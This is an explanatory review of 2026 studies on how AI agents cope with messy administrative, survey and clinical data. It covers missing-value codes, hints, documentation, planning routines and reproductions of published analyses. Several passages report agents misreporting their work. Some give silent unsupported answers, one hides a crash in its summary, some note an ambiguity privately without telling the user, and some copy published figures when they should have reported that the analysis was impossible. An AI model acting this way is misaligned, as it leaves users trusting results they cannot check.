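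The scores also depend on a language model judge, which read the question, the correct reason for refusing and the model's final answer, then assigned 1, 0.5 or 0. Experts had checked the cases, but Shi and colleagues do not report how often people agreed with the judge's scores. Some scores are probably wrong, because deciding whether a refusal gives the right reason is harder than comparing two numbers. But the judge is unlikely to have missed enough refusals to change the result for conflicts, where it found almost none.

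A more basic objection is that refusing is not always the most useful response. In the range hood case, a good analyst might report that the total is 1,151 or 1,133, depending on which record is correct. The manager would learn more from that answer than from a refusal, but the answer would probably score only 0.5 because it includes concrete results.

Some of the "unanswerable" questions also seem to have a reasonable answer. One asked for the average transaction amount among records with transaction data, which could be read as excluding the one supplier of 21 whose amount was blank. A Gemini model averaged the other 20. Shi and colleagues count this as a failure because the average for all 21 is unknown, but many analysts would have done the same and added a note about the missing supplier.

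Even if every partial refusal counted as a full one, GPT-5.5 would score about 32%, still the highest of the eight models. It answered the other two-thirds or so of the questions without properly recognising the problem.

How often a model gives an unsupported answer without warning matters more to someone who relies on an agent's output. On one of the two sets of questions, the eight models made 4,496 attempts at unanswerable questions, and 3,695 of those attempts contained no valid refusal. Shi and colleagues classify 74.8% of these 3,695 as silent unsupported answers. The rest include cases where the model mentioned a problem but overrode it, ran out of steps or returned nothing usable. Silent unsupported answers therefore made up about 61% of the 4,496 attempts.

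All of these questions were designed to be unanswerable, so the result does not estimate how often agents make silent errors in ordinary work. An office's error rate would also depend on how many of its requests cannot be answered from its files.

### Removing the imperfections

Xi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGym2*, tested the effect of imperfections in the opposite direction. Their benchmark, from July 2026, has 437 tasks with realistic complications, and for some of them they took a complication away and ran the task again. They report the average success rate over three attempts:

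| What they removed | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The need to find key information hidden in files | 49.6% → 61.7% | 18.7% → 33.3% |
| The need to discover the right online tools | 46.8% → 53.6% | 26.9% → 33.3% |
| False details in the user's request | 40.7% → 48.1% | 25.0% → 27.8% |

Both models did better with each of the three changes. None of the changes involved cleaning a table, so the results do not show how much dirty data lowers an agent's performance. The first change is the closest to administrative work, where the meaning of a code like 9999 may appear only in a long document that the agent has to find and read. Giving GPT-5 that kind of information directly raised its success rate by 12 points.

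AgentGym2 also has 57 data-analysis tasks in which the agent must clean the files before analysing them. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each succeeded in about 39% of attempts. Xi and colleagues found that agents failed most often while preparing the data.

One of these failures involved a dataset on doctors and immunisation rates in about 150 countries. The agent had to report how many countries and rows were left after cleaning. According to the instructions, the original analysts had removed some countries because the number of doctors was missing or could not be inferred by calculation, which suggests that they had filled in other gaps. The agent read the instructions and then deleted every row with a blank number of doctors, which left 394 rows covering 122 countries. The code ran without crashing, although its output also included a related table with no rows, and the agent's final answer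 was wrong.

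## Experiments that vary how much the agent is told

An agent that adds up a column containing 9999, a code for missing values, may not know how to treat such codes or may not have looked for them. Researchers can separate these explanations by keeping the files the same and changing the instructions. In these experiments, a hazard is a feature of the data that makes the ordinary calculation wrong. An agent notices a hazard when it finds one that nobody mentioned, and handles a named hazard when it treats the data correctly after the request points out the problem.

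Instructions can help in different ways, however. For the payments file in the invented benefits office, "check for unusual values" only reminds the agent to look, "there is a problem in the Amount column" tells it where to look, and "9999 means not recorded" gives it a fact that neither file contains. If the reminder is enough, the agent could have found the problem but wasn't looking for it, whereas if only the fact is enough, looking more carefully would not have helped.

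### A change in the middle of a series

The most direct evidence on administrative records comes from *Three tips we learnt from benchmarking Claude as a quant analyst* by Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation. In 2026, Nesta turned its own past projects into tests for Claude, starting with Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the agent had to combine messy administrative spreadsheets into one consistent dataset. When definitions stayed the same throughout, every run cleaned, joined and standardised the files correctly.

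Nesta then gave the agent the same task with a dataset whose reporting and methodology changed partway through the series:

| What the instructions contained | Runs that produced a comparable series |
|---|---|
| A general request to deal with such changes "as appropriate" | None |
| The year of the change | About 20% |
| The exact change in definition | All |

Under the general request, every run returned a tidy dataset that was wrong.

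Telling the agent only the year of a change may not be enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose an office counts households until 2021 and people from 2022, and its total rises from 10,000 to 23,000. An agent that knows only that something changed in 2022 might scale the later figures down to match the earlier ones, which would also remove any real growth. If it knows that the office switched from households to people, and that households average 2.3 people, it can divide 23,000 by 2.3 and find that the number of households did not change.

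Nesta's agent could make the adjustment once it knew what to adjust. It is unclear whether the agent could have worked out the change without being told, because Nesta does not say whether notes in the spreadsheets explained it. The general request, which was already a reminder to look, had no effect on the results.

Nesta saw similar failures on open-ended matching, cleaning and aggregation tasks that needed domain knowledge or outside context. About 20 to 30% of those runs succeeded.

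Nesta has not published its task files, full prompts or number of runs. If it ran each version ten times, two successes with the year named and none without it would be weak evidence that naming the year helped, because two successes placed at random among the 20 runs would both fall in the group with the year named about 24% of the time. Ten successes with the year named and none without it would be very strong evidence, but only about this one dataset.

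Nesta later repeated its tests with Claude Fable 5 and saw "no visible shifts in results". It gives no separate scores for the two models, so a small improvement could have gone unreported.

Newer models have become better at noticing oddities in at least one other setting. In *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, Altman and Couch (2026) showed models plots of well-known datasets that they had secretly altered, for example by reversing the relationship between a diamond's weight and its price. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly failed to describe the altered plots correctly. Posit (2026), the software company that runs this test, reports that scores rose sharply that spring. But models still seemed much less likely to notice something odd in a plot when the task also included the result of a statistical model.

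In one task, Nesta's agents repeated a difference-in-differences study, which compares the change over time in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. Nesta's analysts had decided that the data violated the method's core assumptions. The agents raised concerns in some runs but never reached that conclusion, and in most runs they presented the evidence as reassuring or inconclusive.

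An unrelated instruction, such as which programming language to use, could also change what a result meant. When Nesta asked the agent to analyse a survey in R, every run reported effects for individuals. When it asked for Python, the runs reported effects for the population. Nesta attributes this to the most popular software packages in each language. Either kind of effect could be valid, but someone who picked a language for convenience would not know that they had also picked the kind of effect.

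### Scoring the data and the warning separately

An agent can also fix a problem without mentioning it, or mention it without fixing it. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, therefore score correct data and reported hazards separately. Their 2026 benchmark, DiscRun-Bench, has ten families of tasks on public data such as river flows, share prices and retail sales. Each family has one version without a hint and two or three others, most of which point to a hazard, making 33 versions in all.

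One program compares the agent's data with known correct values. Another searches its written answer for keywords that show it reported the hazard. The agent passes if its data is correct and it reported the hazard, and gets a "partial" if only one of these is true. Other outcomes include made-up rows, silent errors and answers in an invalid format.

One family of tasks uses the register of Paycheck Protection Program loans, which supported American businesses during the pandemic. The risks are that the agent leaves out a source file, or covers only some of the records, without saying so. Without a hint, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent 19 steps working out which records referred to the same entity and got a partial score of 0.56 out of 1. In separate runs with two of the hints, it passed in 11 and 16 steps. The hints seem to have saved it from exploring choices that did not matter.

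Another family uses Chicago's food inspection records, where the hazard is again undisclosed partial coverage. In two runs without a hint, Sonnet 4.6 reported the hazard, but the scorer rejected both answers because they were wrapped in an extra layer of formatting. When Chen and Arifuzzaman removed that layer, the answers still scored only 0.062 because they did not meet most of the data requirements.

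Sonnet 4.6 passed 16 (70%) of the 23 versions outside the no-hint set. Chen and Arifuzzaman describe this as well above its pass rate on matching tasks without hints. But in their published results, it also passed seven of the ten no-hint versions when it had the same files and an equally specific request. The two pass rates are weak evidence that hints help, because the versions require agents to report different hazards and each result comes from a single run.

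In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, attempted each task three times. It reported 57% of the hazards that the prompt did not name and 76% of those that a task required it to report, most of which the prompt did name. This gap is better evidence that noticing a hazard is harder than handling it, although the two groups contain different hazards.

Both models caught some hazards almost every time and missed others almost every time. Sonnet 4.6 missed none of 19 unit-conversion hazards, and Haiku 4.5 missed one of 19. When the documentation supplied with a file described a different format from the file's, Sonnet missed the mismatch 18 times out of 19 and Haiku 18 times out of 18. Checking a file against its documentation is less common than checking units, but it is often necessary with administrative data, because offices change their forms without updating the guide.

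*Exploring Agentic Approaches for Data Issue Detection and Repair in AI-Assisted Visualization* (2026) similarly found that models could identify some problems within a single field but were unreliable when a problem involved several fields, the structure of the table or facts from outside it.

### Adding documentation

Documentation might seem the obvious way to supply missing facts. DiscRun-Bench tests this by giving the agent a generic request with only the data files, a specific request with the same files, or the specific request with documentation added. These are Sonnet 4.6's results on three tasks without hints:

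| Task | Generic request | Specific request | Specific request and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan register | Pass | Partial | Pass |
| Food inspections | Partial | Invalid format | Pass |
| Combining two sets of country statistics | Invalid format | Pass | Invalid format |

The documentation may have helped with the loans. With the food inspections, the improvement could just mean that the formatting accident did not happen again. With the country statistics, the agent used up steps reading the extra material and reached its limit before it could submit a valid answer. On the 23 other versions, Sonnet passed 16 without documentation (70%) and 13 with it (57%). With one run each, a difference of three passes could easily be chance.

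The food inspection task also exposed a weakness in the keyword scoring. When the documentation was available, GPT-4o-mini, an older model, repeated the documentation's terms in its explanation but wrote code that did not follow the policy they described. A keyword search can credit an agent for such an explanation, and it can also miss a real warning that uses unexpected words.

### Plan, run, verify, resolve

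Chen and Arifuzzaman then tested whether a fixed routine could get an agent to report hazards without anyone naming them. Plan-Run-Verify-Resolve has four steps:

1. **Plan.** The model reads the task brief once and writes a short guide covering the goals, the files it will probably need and the topics the answer should address.
2. **Run.** The usual agent does the work with this guide added to its instructions. It may depart from the guide where the data contradict it.
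3. **Verify.** The model reviews the submitted answer, and an ordinary program checks the format of each output file. If the format check fails, the answer fails, whatever the model concluded.
4. **Resolve.** If the answer fails, the model either writes corrections and sends the task back to Run, or stops and flags it for a person.

The routine is the same for every task and contains no facts about the particular dataset. They tested it with Haiku 4.5 on 39 combinations of task and instructions, three times each:

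| Model | Mean score | Hazards reported | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 alone | 0.71 | 0.74 | 46% |
| Haiku 4.5 with the routine | 0.90 | 0.90 | 62% |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 0.82 | 0.85 | 67% |

The mean score rose by about 25%. Haiku with the routine scored higher than Sonnet alone at roughly a quarter of the list price, although Sonnet passed slightly more often. The routine raised the reporting of unnamed hazards from 57% to 74%, so it helped Haiku notice problems as well as handle named ones.

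Chen and Arifuzzaman attribute 57% of the gain in score to planning, which made the agent's first attempt better. Another 48% came from accepting answers with the extra layer of formatting, and 6% from reviewing and retrying. Tasks that got worse took away 10%. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Self-review contributed very little. Sometimes the plan identified a decision without choosing an option. In other cases it stated a requirement, the agent did not follow it, and the review missed the deviation. The model reviewed the submitted answer and the results of the format check but ran no new checks on the data, so it was unlikely to catch a wrong join in a well-formatted file.

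Some of Haiku's gain from the routine came from better formatting, which weakens the claim that the routine made it more careful. About 15% of Haiku's runs without the routine had the extra layer, and the scorer rejected them even though some of the answers were otherwise acceptable. The researchers could re-score only about 30% of these rejected runs, because the other files had been too large to keep. They estimate that formatting accounts for 14% to 71% of the gain in score.

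It may also account for some of the gain in reported hazards, though they could not measure how much. In the extreme case where every rejected answer counted as reporting nothing, Haiku's rate on its other runs would have been about 0.87 (0.74 / 0.85), and most of the rise to 0.90 would come from answers no longer being rejected. Planning probably had a larger effect than this extreme case implies, but the rise from 0.74 to 0.90 is not a clean measure of it.

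The routine did not help the two weaker models tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did not make good use of the plan, and GPT-4o-mini ran out of room for text before it could submit a clean answer. The routine was not tested on Sonnet or any stronger model.

### Warnings that leave something out

Larger and newer models can benefit from a much simpler intervention. In *ArrivalBench* (Kothari, 2026), agents wrote scripts to update a table whenever new records arrived, as an office might with a monthly payments file. The agents could test their scripts only on a clean set of records. Kothari then ran the finished scripts on records that arrived late, twice, out of order or after a crash, and compared the results with a total calculated from the complete list.

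Almost all the scripts passed the clean test. In October 2026, Kothari reported how often those scripts later produced a wrong table without crashing, with and without a paragraph in the prompt warning that such deliveries could happen:

| Model | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.2% | 35.1% |

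The two strongest models could handle these hazards but had sometimes failed to guard against them. Even with zero failures on 40 tasks, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7.5%.

Sonnet 5's improvement is smaller than it looks. The warning led it to add rules that reject repeated records, and those rules often stopped the script when a repeat arrived. Its crash rate rose from 9% to 37%, and the share of scripts that failed in either way fell only from 51% to 44%. An office would usually prefer the crash, because staff would then know that the table needed fixing.

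Kothari also tried an instruction that described how to build the script without mentioning any hazard. It told the model to add a record only if its ID was not already present. Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 then had no silent failures, but Sonnet 5 had them in 54.4% of cases, no better than with no instruction. Sonnet 5's code compared each new record with the stored ones but not with the other new ones. If a delivery contained the same sale twice, the script added both copies because neither was stored yet. In one example, revenue came out at 675 instead of 425.

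Someone typed Wei Chen's payment twice into the same file, which is a similar kind of duplicate. Kothari had thought the instruction was complete. Even a person who knows about duplicates can describe only some of the ways they occur, and a model that follows the description closely may miss the rest.

A hint can also discourage an agent from checking the data. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, a set of database tests from 2025, includes a question requiring six facts about a company. In 15 of 480 attempts, the models first looked at a sample of the data, and 93% of those attempts succeeded. When hints were added, including one about the database's structure, no model looked at a sample. The average number of correct attempts per model still rose from 5.8 to 7.3 out of 30, but the best model overall, Qwen3 235B, got worse.

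### Making the agent describe the data first

If agents fail because they do not inspect the data, making them inspect it should help even when nobody tells them what they will find. Yuan, Ranka and colleagues tested this on spreadsheets in *Walk Before You Run*, comparing three conditions. In the first, the agent had only the files. In the second, it began by writing its own structured description of the tables and how they were connected. In the third, it received a correct description that people had prepared. The descriptions did not contain answers to the questions.

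The researchers give detailed results for two difficult tasks:

| Task and model | Files only | Own description | Correct description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocating vehicles to depots, Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Allocating vehicles to depots, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Repairing a financial model, GPT-5.4 | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

In all three cases, the model did better after writing its own description, even though this gave it no new facts. The correct description helped further in two cases, but Gemini did worse with it than with the one it had written. Yuan and colleagues suggest that writing the description may have made Gemini inspect the tables more closely. With only nine questions, the difference between seven and nine correct answers could also be chance.

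The pattern was broadly similar on a real workbook from a vitamin D study, where the agent had to combine repeated skin measurements for each participant in summer and winter. However, when the models described a workbook, they often misunderstood its structure. They could read ordinary tables but missed relationships that the layout only implied. An agent that bases its analysis on such a description will repeat the mistake unless someone who knows the data corrects it first.

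Xu and colleagues saw a related failure in PrepBench, where models without a scan of the full tables often failed to clean up column headers, even when their sample contained suspicious names. Scanning helped most consistently with headers, which are easy to fix once a model notices them. Other irregularities were more varied and harder to spot, and weaker models sometimes misread the scan results and cleaned too much.

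### Whether asking is enough

Chen and Arifuzzaman conclude that silent failure depends largely on what the agent's routine requires it to report. Kothari's results with the strongest models partly support this, since giving them one paragraph that listed the hazards removed every silent failure in the test. But whoever wrote that paragraph already had to know that records can arrive late or twice.

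Nesta's general request asked the agent to deal with changes in reporting, yet no run succeeded, so missing instructions are a less likely explanation for its results. Similarly, warnings in TrustDABench's prompts raised refusal scores, but the scores stayed low. In its data on Claude Code, Anthropic found that success correlated with how well a person understood the problem, not with whether they had trained in coding. However, people who understand a problem may also choose tasks that suit the tool.

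Both readings can be right about different hazards. A model's training covers converting pounds to kilograms, so a routine that prompts it to check units can be enough. Its general training would not tell it that one office began counting people instead of households in 2022. It could still detect the jump in the series and flag it for the user, who would need to be able to explain the jump but would not have to anticipate the hazard.

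In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this. They made the target ambiguous in 51 prediction tasks. In one, they renamed the column to predict from "count" to "val_1", added an equally plausible column called "val_2", and asked the agent to predict the "value". Nothing in the files showed which column the user meant.

Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the wrong column in 39 to 63% of tasks. They flagged the ambiguity in at most 4% of final answers. In some of the failures, the model had acknowledged the ambiguity in its working but didn't tell the user.

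When the agent could ask one question before starting, the share of tasks in which it chose the right column rose from 27% to 71% for GPT-5.4 and from 55% to 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is a best case, because another model answered the questions truthfully from a record of the correct target. A real colleague might be away or might not know why a figure changed four years ago.

The agents were also poor at judging when to ask. When their instructions encouraged questions, they often asked unnecessary ones on clear tasks. In the column tasks, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's unnecessary questions were about style. When the instructions discouraged questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro still asked questions on 94% of the ambiguous column tasks and on none of the clear ones. But GPT-5.4 never asked under the same instructions in a separate set of tasks, where the missing information was how the user would measure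 success.

Stoisser and colleagues planted these ambiguities, so the rates do not show how often ordinary requests are ambiguous in the same way. In Nesta's test, the general request at least mentioned that reporting might have changed, which gave the agent a good reason to ask what had changed and when. Nesta does not say whether its agents could ask questions, but every run delivered a finished dataset.

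## Agents' work compared with researchers' own

Another way to judge an agent is to give it data that researchers have already prepared or analysed for their own purposes and check whether it reaches the same result. The agent then faces the difficulties the researchers faced, rather than ones a tester planted. But the researchers' result, which serves as the reference answer, may also contain mistakes.

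Most of these comparisons use surveys or medical records, which have many of the same problems as payroll and benefit claims data, including missing-value codes and categories that change from year to year.

### Preparing a cohort study for analysis

The Next Steps survey has followed a group of people in England since they were 14. The raw files are hard to use because the answer codes differ between rounds. Experienced researchers wrote scripts that turn six rounds of files into one clean dataset, and a colleague reviewed their code.

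*Agentic coding without the cloud* (Nixon, Wright and colleagues, University College London, July 2026) tested agents on this dataset. The study divided the preparation into 20 tasks with 102 variables in all. Data agreements often forbid researchers from sending personal records to an outside company, so the study used eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. All eight are far smaller than the strongest models of December 2026.

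Each model attempted each task three times, writing its code in R. The prompt listed the meaning of the codes in the raw files and spelled out the steps for building each variable. A program then compared every variable with the researchers' version, cell by cell. A categorical variable counted as correct if at least 95% of its cells matched, while a numerical variable had to be virtually identical.

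| Model | Variables correct | Variables correct, ignoring missing values | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.2% | 94.4% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 82.2% | 86.5% | 73.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.3% | 89.0% | 60.0% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 76.4% | 90.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 75.3% | 93.0% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.9% | 79.8% | 53.3% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 55.1% | 80.5% | 38.3% |

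The eighth model, Gemma 4 E4B, never produced a valid result because it could not format its responses as the agent program required.

Missing values account for about 60% of Gemma 4 31B's incorrect variables. The share of variables it got wrong falls from 13.8% to 5.6% when the comparison ignores missing values. Its lead over Qwen3.5-35B also shrinks, from 11 points to 1.4, so missing values explain most of the gap between the models.

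Some of these mismatches would not harm an analysis. The researchers' dataset has separate codes for people who refused to answer and people to whom a question did not apply. Swapping the two codes is an error, but it will not change an average that leaves out both groups. The score counts that swap the same as an error that causes a code to be treated as a real value.

Difficulty varied greatly between tasks. All seven models built the language variable correctly every time and had almost no trouble with body mass index. None completed housing tenure in any of 21 attempts, although the prompt explained how to derive it. Body mass index has the same definition everywhere, whereas the housing tenure categories are specific to this survey, so a model has to learn them from the supplied codes. Tasks with longer prompts had lower completion rates (correlation −0.75), mainly because prompts were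 longer when there were more codes to explain.

Nixon and colleagues also tried a short prompt that named the variables and categories but left out the steps. Gemma's share of correct variables fell from 86.2% to 63.1%. The share was only 76.5% even without missing values, so the model also made other choices that differed from the researchers'. Some of those choices may have been reasonable. For example, Gemma used the ethnicity categories from the earlier rounds, while the researchers chose the broader ones from later rounds.

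The comparison somewhat favours the researchers, because a second person had checked their work, while the agents' work was a single unreviewed attempt. Nobody measured how many of the 102 variables a researcher would get right in a first draft.

### A 1 where there should be a −1

To find out whether such errors affect results, Nixon and colleagues ran the same six simple regressions on the researchers', Gemma's and Ministral's versions of the data. Gemma's version gave the same coefficients as the researchers' in all six.

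Ministral's script ran without warnings, and its income variable looked normal. In the researchers' version, people to whom the income question at age 32 did not apply had the code −1. Ministral wrote 1 instead. These were the effects on the three regressions that had income as the outcome, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Groups compared | Researchers' data | Ministral's data |
|---|---|---|
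| White and Black African | 54.2 (−6.0 to 114) | 165 (106 to 224) |
| In paid work at 19, and everyone else | −38.6 (−64.2 to −12.2) | 10.6 (−14.8 to 36.0) |
| Male and female | 46.1 (25.4 to 66.8) | 38.0 (17.1 to 58.9) |

The coefficients are in pounds. In the researchers' data, the interval for ethnicity includes zero, so there may be no difference in income. In Ministral's data, the difference is three times as large and looks well established. The coefficient for work at 19 changes from a clear negative association in the researchers' data to a small positive one in Ministral's that could be chance.

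An analyst can easily exclude −1, because income bands are never negative. A filter for negative values doesn't remove the code 1, so people with that code are counted as having a very low income. As in the earlier example with 999,996, this distorts the comparison between two groups if one has the code more often.

The three regressions with body mass index as the outcome would not have revealed the problem. Two of Ministral's coefficients were identical to the researchers', and the third was −0.66 instead of −0.68. That small difference came from another mistake in how the model filled gaps in the sex variable, which created some missing values but rarely mixed up men and women.

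Gemma's perfect result shows less than it would have if the regressions had used harder variables. They used ethnicity, sex, economic activity, income and body mass index, and Gemma had completed all five of those tasks in all three attempts. A regression on housing tenure or education, where it never succeeded, would have been a harder test. Ministral's income data met the scoring threshold in two of its three attempts, so the damage probably came from the third. Someone who ran the model once would not know whether their data met the threshold.

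The 95% threshold also hides some errors. Scores changed little when Nixon and colleagues set the threshold anywhere between 80% and 95% but dropped steeply at 100%, so many variables counted as correct contained at least a few wrong cells.

### The same 184 eyes

Larger models also make this kind of mistake. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a clinical dataset between February and July 2026. The dataset covers 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London for age-related macular degeneration, which damages central vision. Fu and others had already published an analysis of these records, along with the data and the R script.

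The researchers ran the agent 27 times. In nine runs it only proposed research questions. In another nine it received definitions of three outcomes, wrote its own analysis plan and carried it out. In the last nine it received a plan the researchers had drafted from the published methods. Three versions of Claude (Chat, Code and Cowork) each did three runs of each kind. Cowork gives the agent the most freedom, including the choice of programming language.

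One outcome was the time an eye took to reach a visual acuity of at least 70 letters on a standard chart. The published analysis of this outcome included 5,978 eyes. All six Chat and Code runs that wrote their own plan each included 5,794, losing 184 eyes (3%).

The cause was a strict inequality. A condition such as "greater than 0" drops records with a value of exactly 0, while "greater than or equal to 0" keeps them. Both versions run without an error, so only someone who knows where the boundary should be can tell which is right.

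The missing eyes barely affected the main results. The median time to reach 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run. In the published analysis, an eye that started with five more letters reached that target at 1.434 times the rate (the hazard ratio). Five of the six runs reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 per letter, which is about 1.44 for five letters (1.075⁵). A clinician who compared these figures with the published ones would have seen no sign of the lost records. In another dataset, losing the records on the boundary could easily change the results.

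When the researchers asked Claude about the study in separate sessions with no files attached, it gave the correct published figure of 5,978, possibly with the help of a web search. Its analyses still reported 5,794, because that was what its code had counted. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent was computing its results, not reciting them.

The boundary error disappeared with the researchers' plan, which stated the eligibility rules explicitly. Wu and colleagues write that every completed run then had the published number of eyes, but their table lists 5,809 for one of the eight runs.

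### Good plans and bad code

A precise plan did not guarantee correct code. In the most precise of its nine plans, the agent specified that visual acuity should enter the model as a number, in steps of five letters. Its script instead entered visual acuity as a set of categories and crashed. The agent corrected the script and reran it, but did not mention the crash in its summary.

The most detailed plan excluded the number of injections from the regression formula, but the code included it and produced a hazard ratio of 1.329. The least specific plan led to the right number of eyes and a hazard ratio of 1.427, close to the published 1.434. Nine plans are too few to show that planning makes no difference, but a manager who has approved an agent's plan has not yet checked its analysis.

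The researchers' own plan also excluded the injection count and gave the reason. Wu and colleagues report that the agent still included the count whenever it used the data structure described in the plan. In four of the eight completed runs, the hazard ratio fell to between 1.22 and 1.26. The researchers suggest that language models follow instructions to do something more reliably than instructions to leave something out.

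The worst of these runs was the one with 5,809 eyes. The plan required the agent to divide each eye's follow-up into intervals, with one row per interval, so that variables such as treatment could change over time. The published analysis had 35,949 rows, but the agent, working in Python instead of R, produced 83,088 from the same follow-up.

The error raised the model's concordance from 0.749 to 0.867. Concordance measures how often a model correctly predicts which of two cases will reach an outcome first, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The faulty analysis therefore appeared to fit the data better than the correct one, so an analyst who chose between runs by fit would have picked it.

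In the same run, the agent also reversed the direction of another result, reporting that eyes with better vision at the start kept good vision for a shorter time. It called this paradoxical and offered an explanation. Of the 17 written summaries, a clinician rated eight as fully satisfactory and two, including the one from this run, as having serious problems. The other summary with serious problems included a claim that one drug worked better than another, which the published study had not found.

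None of these errors came from dirty data, because the earlier team had cleaned the dataset by hand before publishing it.

### Choices that a paper leaves out

Even a well-prepared dataset does not record every decision that went into an analysis. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by asking agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from two published tables in a 2014 study of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5.5, and varied how much of the original material the agents could see.

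Given a general description but no regression specification, Claude Code matched the direction and significance level of 68.6% of the coefficients, and Codex 77.8%. With the specification, the shares rose to 92.5% and 97.8%. But even then, Claude Code matched only 17.2% of the published odds ratios to three decimal places, and Codex 58.1%. Given the original code, both agents matched essentially everything.

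Alizadeh and colleagues traced the remaining differences mainly to four choices that appear in neither the paper nor its supplement:

- how to treat the value 999,996, which means "no answer" in the 1996 household income data
- whether to count people outside the labour force as self-employed or not
- how to convert two different sets of education codes into three levels
- which country to use as the baseline for comparisons

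The original team's code specifies all four choices. Without it, the agents chose differently from one run to the next, and the number of people in the analysis varied by up to about 1,000 for a single outcome. For example, one script may turn the income code 999,996 into a blank and drop everyone who has it, while another may fill in a value and keep them.

The researchers mostly blame the paper's documentation rather than the agents. That is probably right for the exact figures, since an agent cannot guess which of several reasonable choices someone made in 2014. But their account of the four choices is not entirely consistent, because they write elsewhere that their instructions to the agents included the conversion of the education codes. In that case, the agents should not have had to guess it.

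Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, ran a similar test on 48 economics and political science papers. Human reviewers had already confirmed that the original code reproduced the results. The agents received the data and a description of the methods, but not the code or the results.

The best agent was GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, an open-source agent program. It got the sign right for 91% of the coefficients it produced, and more than 80% of them fell within 1.96 standard errors of the published value, which is the margin of a 95% confidence interval. The same model in a simpler program got the sign right 75% of the time. Guessing "positive" every time would have been right 68% of the time.

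Some of the differences came from codes that the paper did not explain. One dataset recorded political parties as numbers, and the paper did not state which number meant Democrats. Claude Code used 100, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly used 200. Both scripts ran, and each produced a full table of results supposedly about Democrats.

A language model attributed the errors to gaps in the papers more often than to mistakes by the agents. This breakdown is rough. People who checked a sample agreed that 49 of 53 differences were meaningful, but confirmed the stated cause in only 33 of 49 cases.

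### Cancer registries and survey weights

The closest of these studies to administrative data uses the US cancer registries, which record diagnosis, treatment and survival. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, had GPT-5.6 Sol reproduce 20 published papers based on these records. They broke the papers' findings into 2,190 claims. A numerical claim counted as reproduced if the agent's figure was within 5% of the published one.

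The agent reproduced 77.4% of the claims in this October 2026 study and came close on another 3.5%. It failed on 420, for these reasons:

| Reason | Claims |
|---|---|
| Data unavailable, or changed since publication | 251 |
| Mistake by the agent | 48 |
| Paper did not describe the analysis precisely enough | 47 |
| Original software unavailable | 28 |
| Cause unknown | 26 |
| Probable mistake in the scoring | 20 |

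By this count, the agent's mistakes affected about 2% of all claims. In 13 of the 48 cases, it had selected the wrong patients. The largest category reflects how organisations commonly revise their administrative records. One registry, Detroit, left the main dataset in 2022, so even a perfect script would no longer return some of the published figures. The share of claims reproduced also varied widely between papers, from 53% to 99.5%.

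Survey data pose a different problem, because each respondent has a weight, which is the number of people in the population they represent. Three respondents with weights of 80, 120 and 200 represent 400 people. A script that ignores the weights runs without an error message, but it counts 3 people instead of 400 and treats the three incomes equally when it averages them.

Mathematica, an American policy research company, tested models on 35 tasks using the American Community Survey, whose data include survey weights. The models wrote and ran Python code, and the researchers compared the answers with validated estimates (Dotter and Shao, 2026, *Trusting your LLM*). Accuracy on descriptive tasks ranged from 75% to 92%, depending on the model, according to a summary of the work with the same title (Nigenda, Dotter and Burns, 2026).

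ChatGPT 5.1 got every causal inference task right but not every population estimate, although causal methods are usually harder to learn. This may be because causal methods follow standard procedures, while a population estimate depends on using the right weight for each survey. Nigenda and colleagues also found that poorly labelled variables and weak documentation lowered every model's accuracy.

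### Seeing the code and seeing the answer

Agents do much better when they only have to run the researchers' own code. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave agents the code and data from 54 papers and asked them 221 questions about the results. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 answered 93.4% correctly and got every question right for 78.0% of the papers. The figures for Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex were 62.1% and 35.8%, partly because it often could not get old code to run.

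These rates come from a favourable case. The researchers had removed papers whose code did not work and kept only results that came out the same three times in a row. The agents also did not need to decide how to treat a missing-value code, because the original researchers had already done so in the script.

The benchmark includes ten questions that can't be answered from the supplied files because data or code are missing. Claude Code and Codex both recognised all ten as unanswerable. When the researchers repeated the test with the published paper in the folder, accuracy on these questions fell to 63.3% for Claude Code and 90.0% for Codex. The agents sometimes took the number from the paper instead of reporting that the analysis was impossible.

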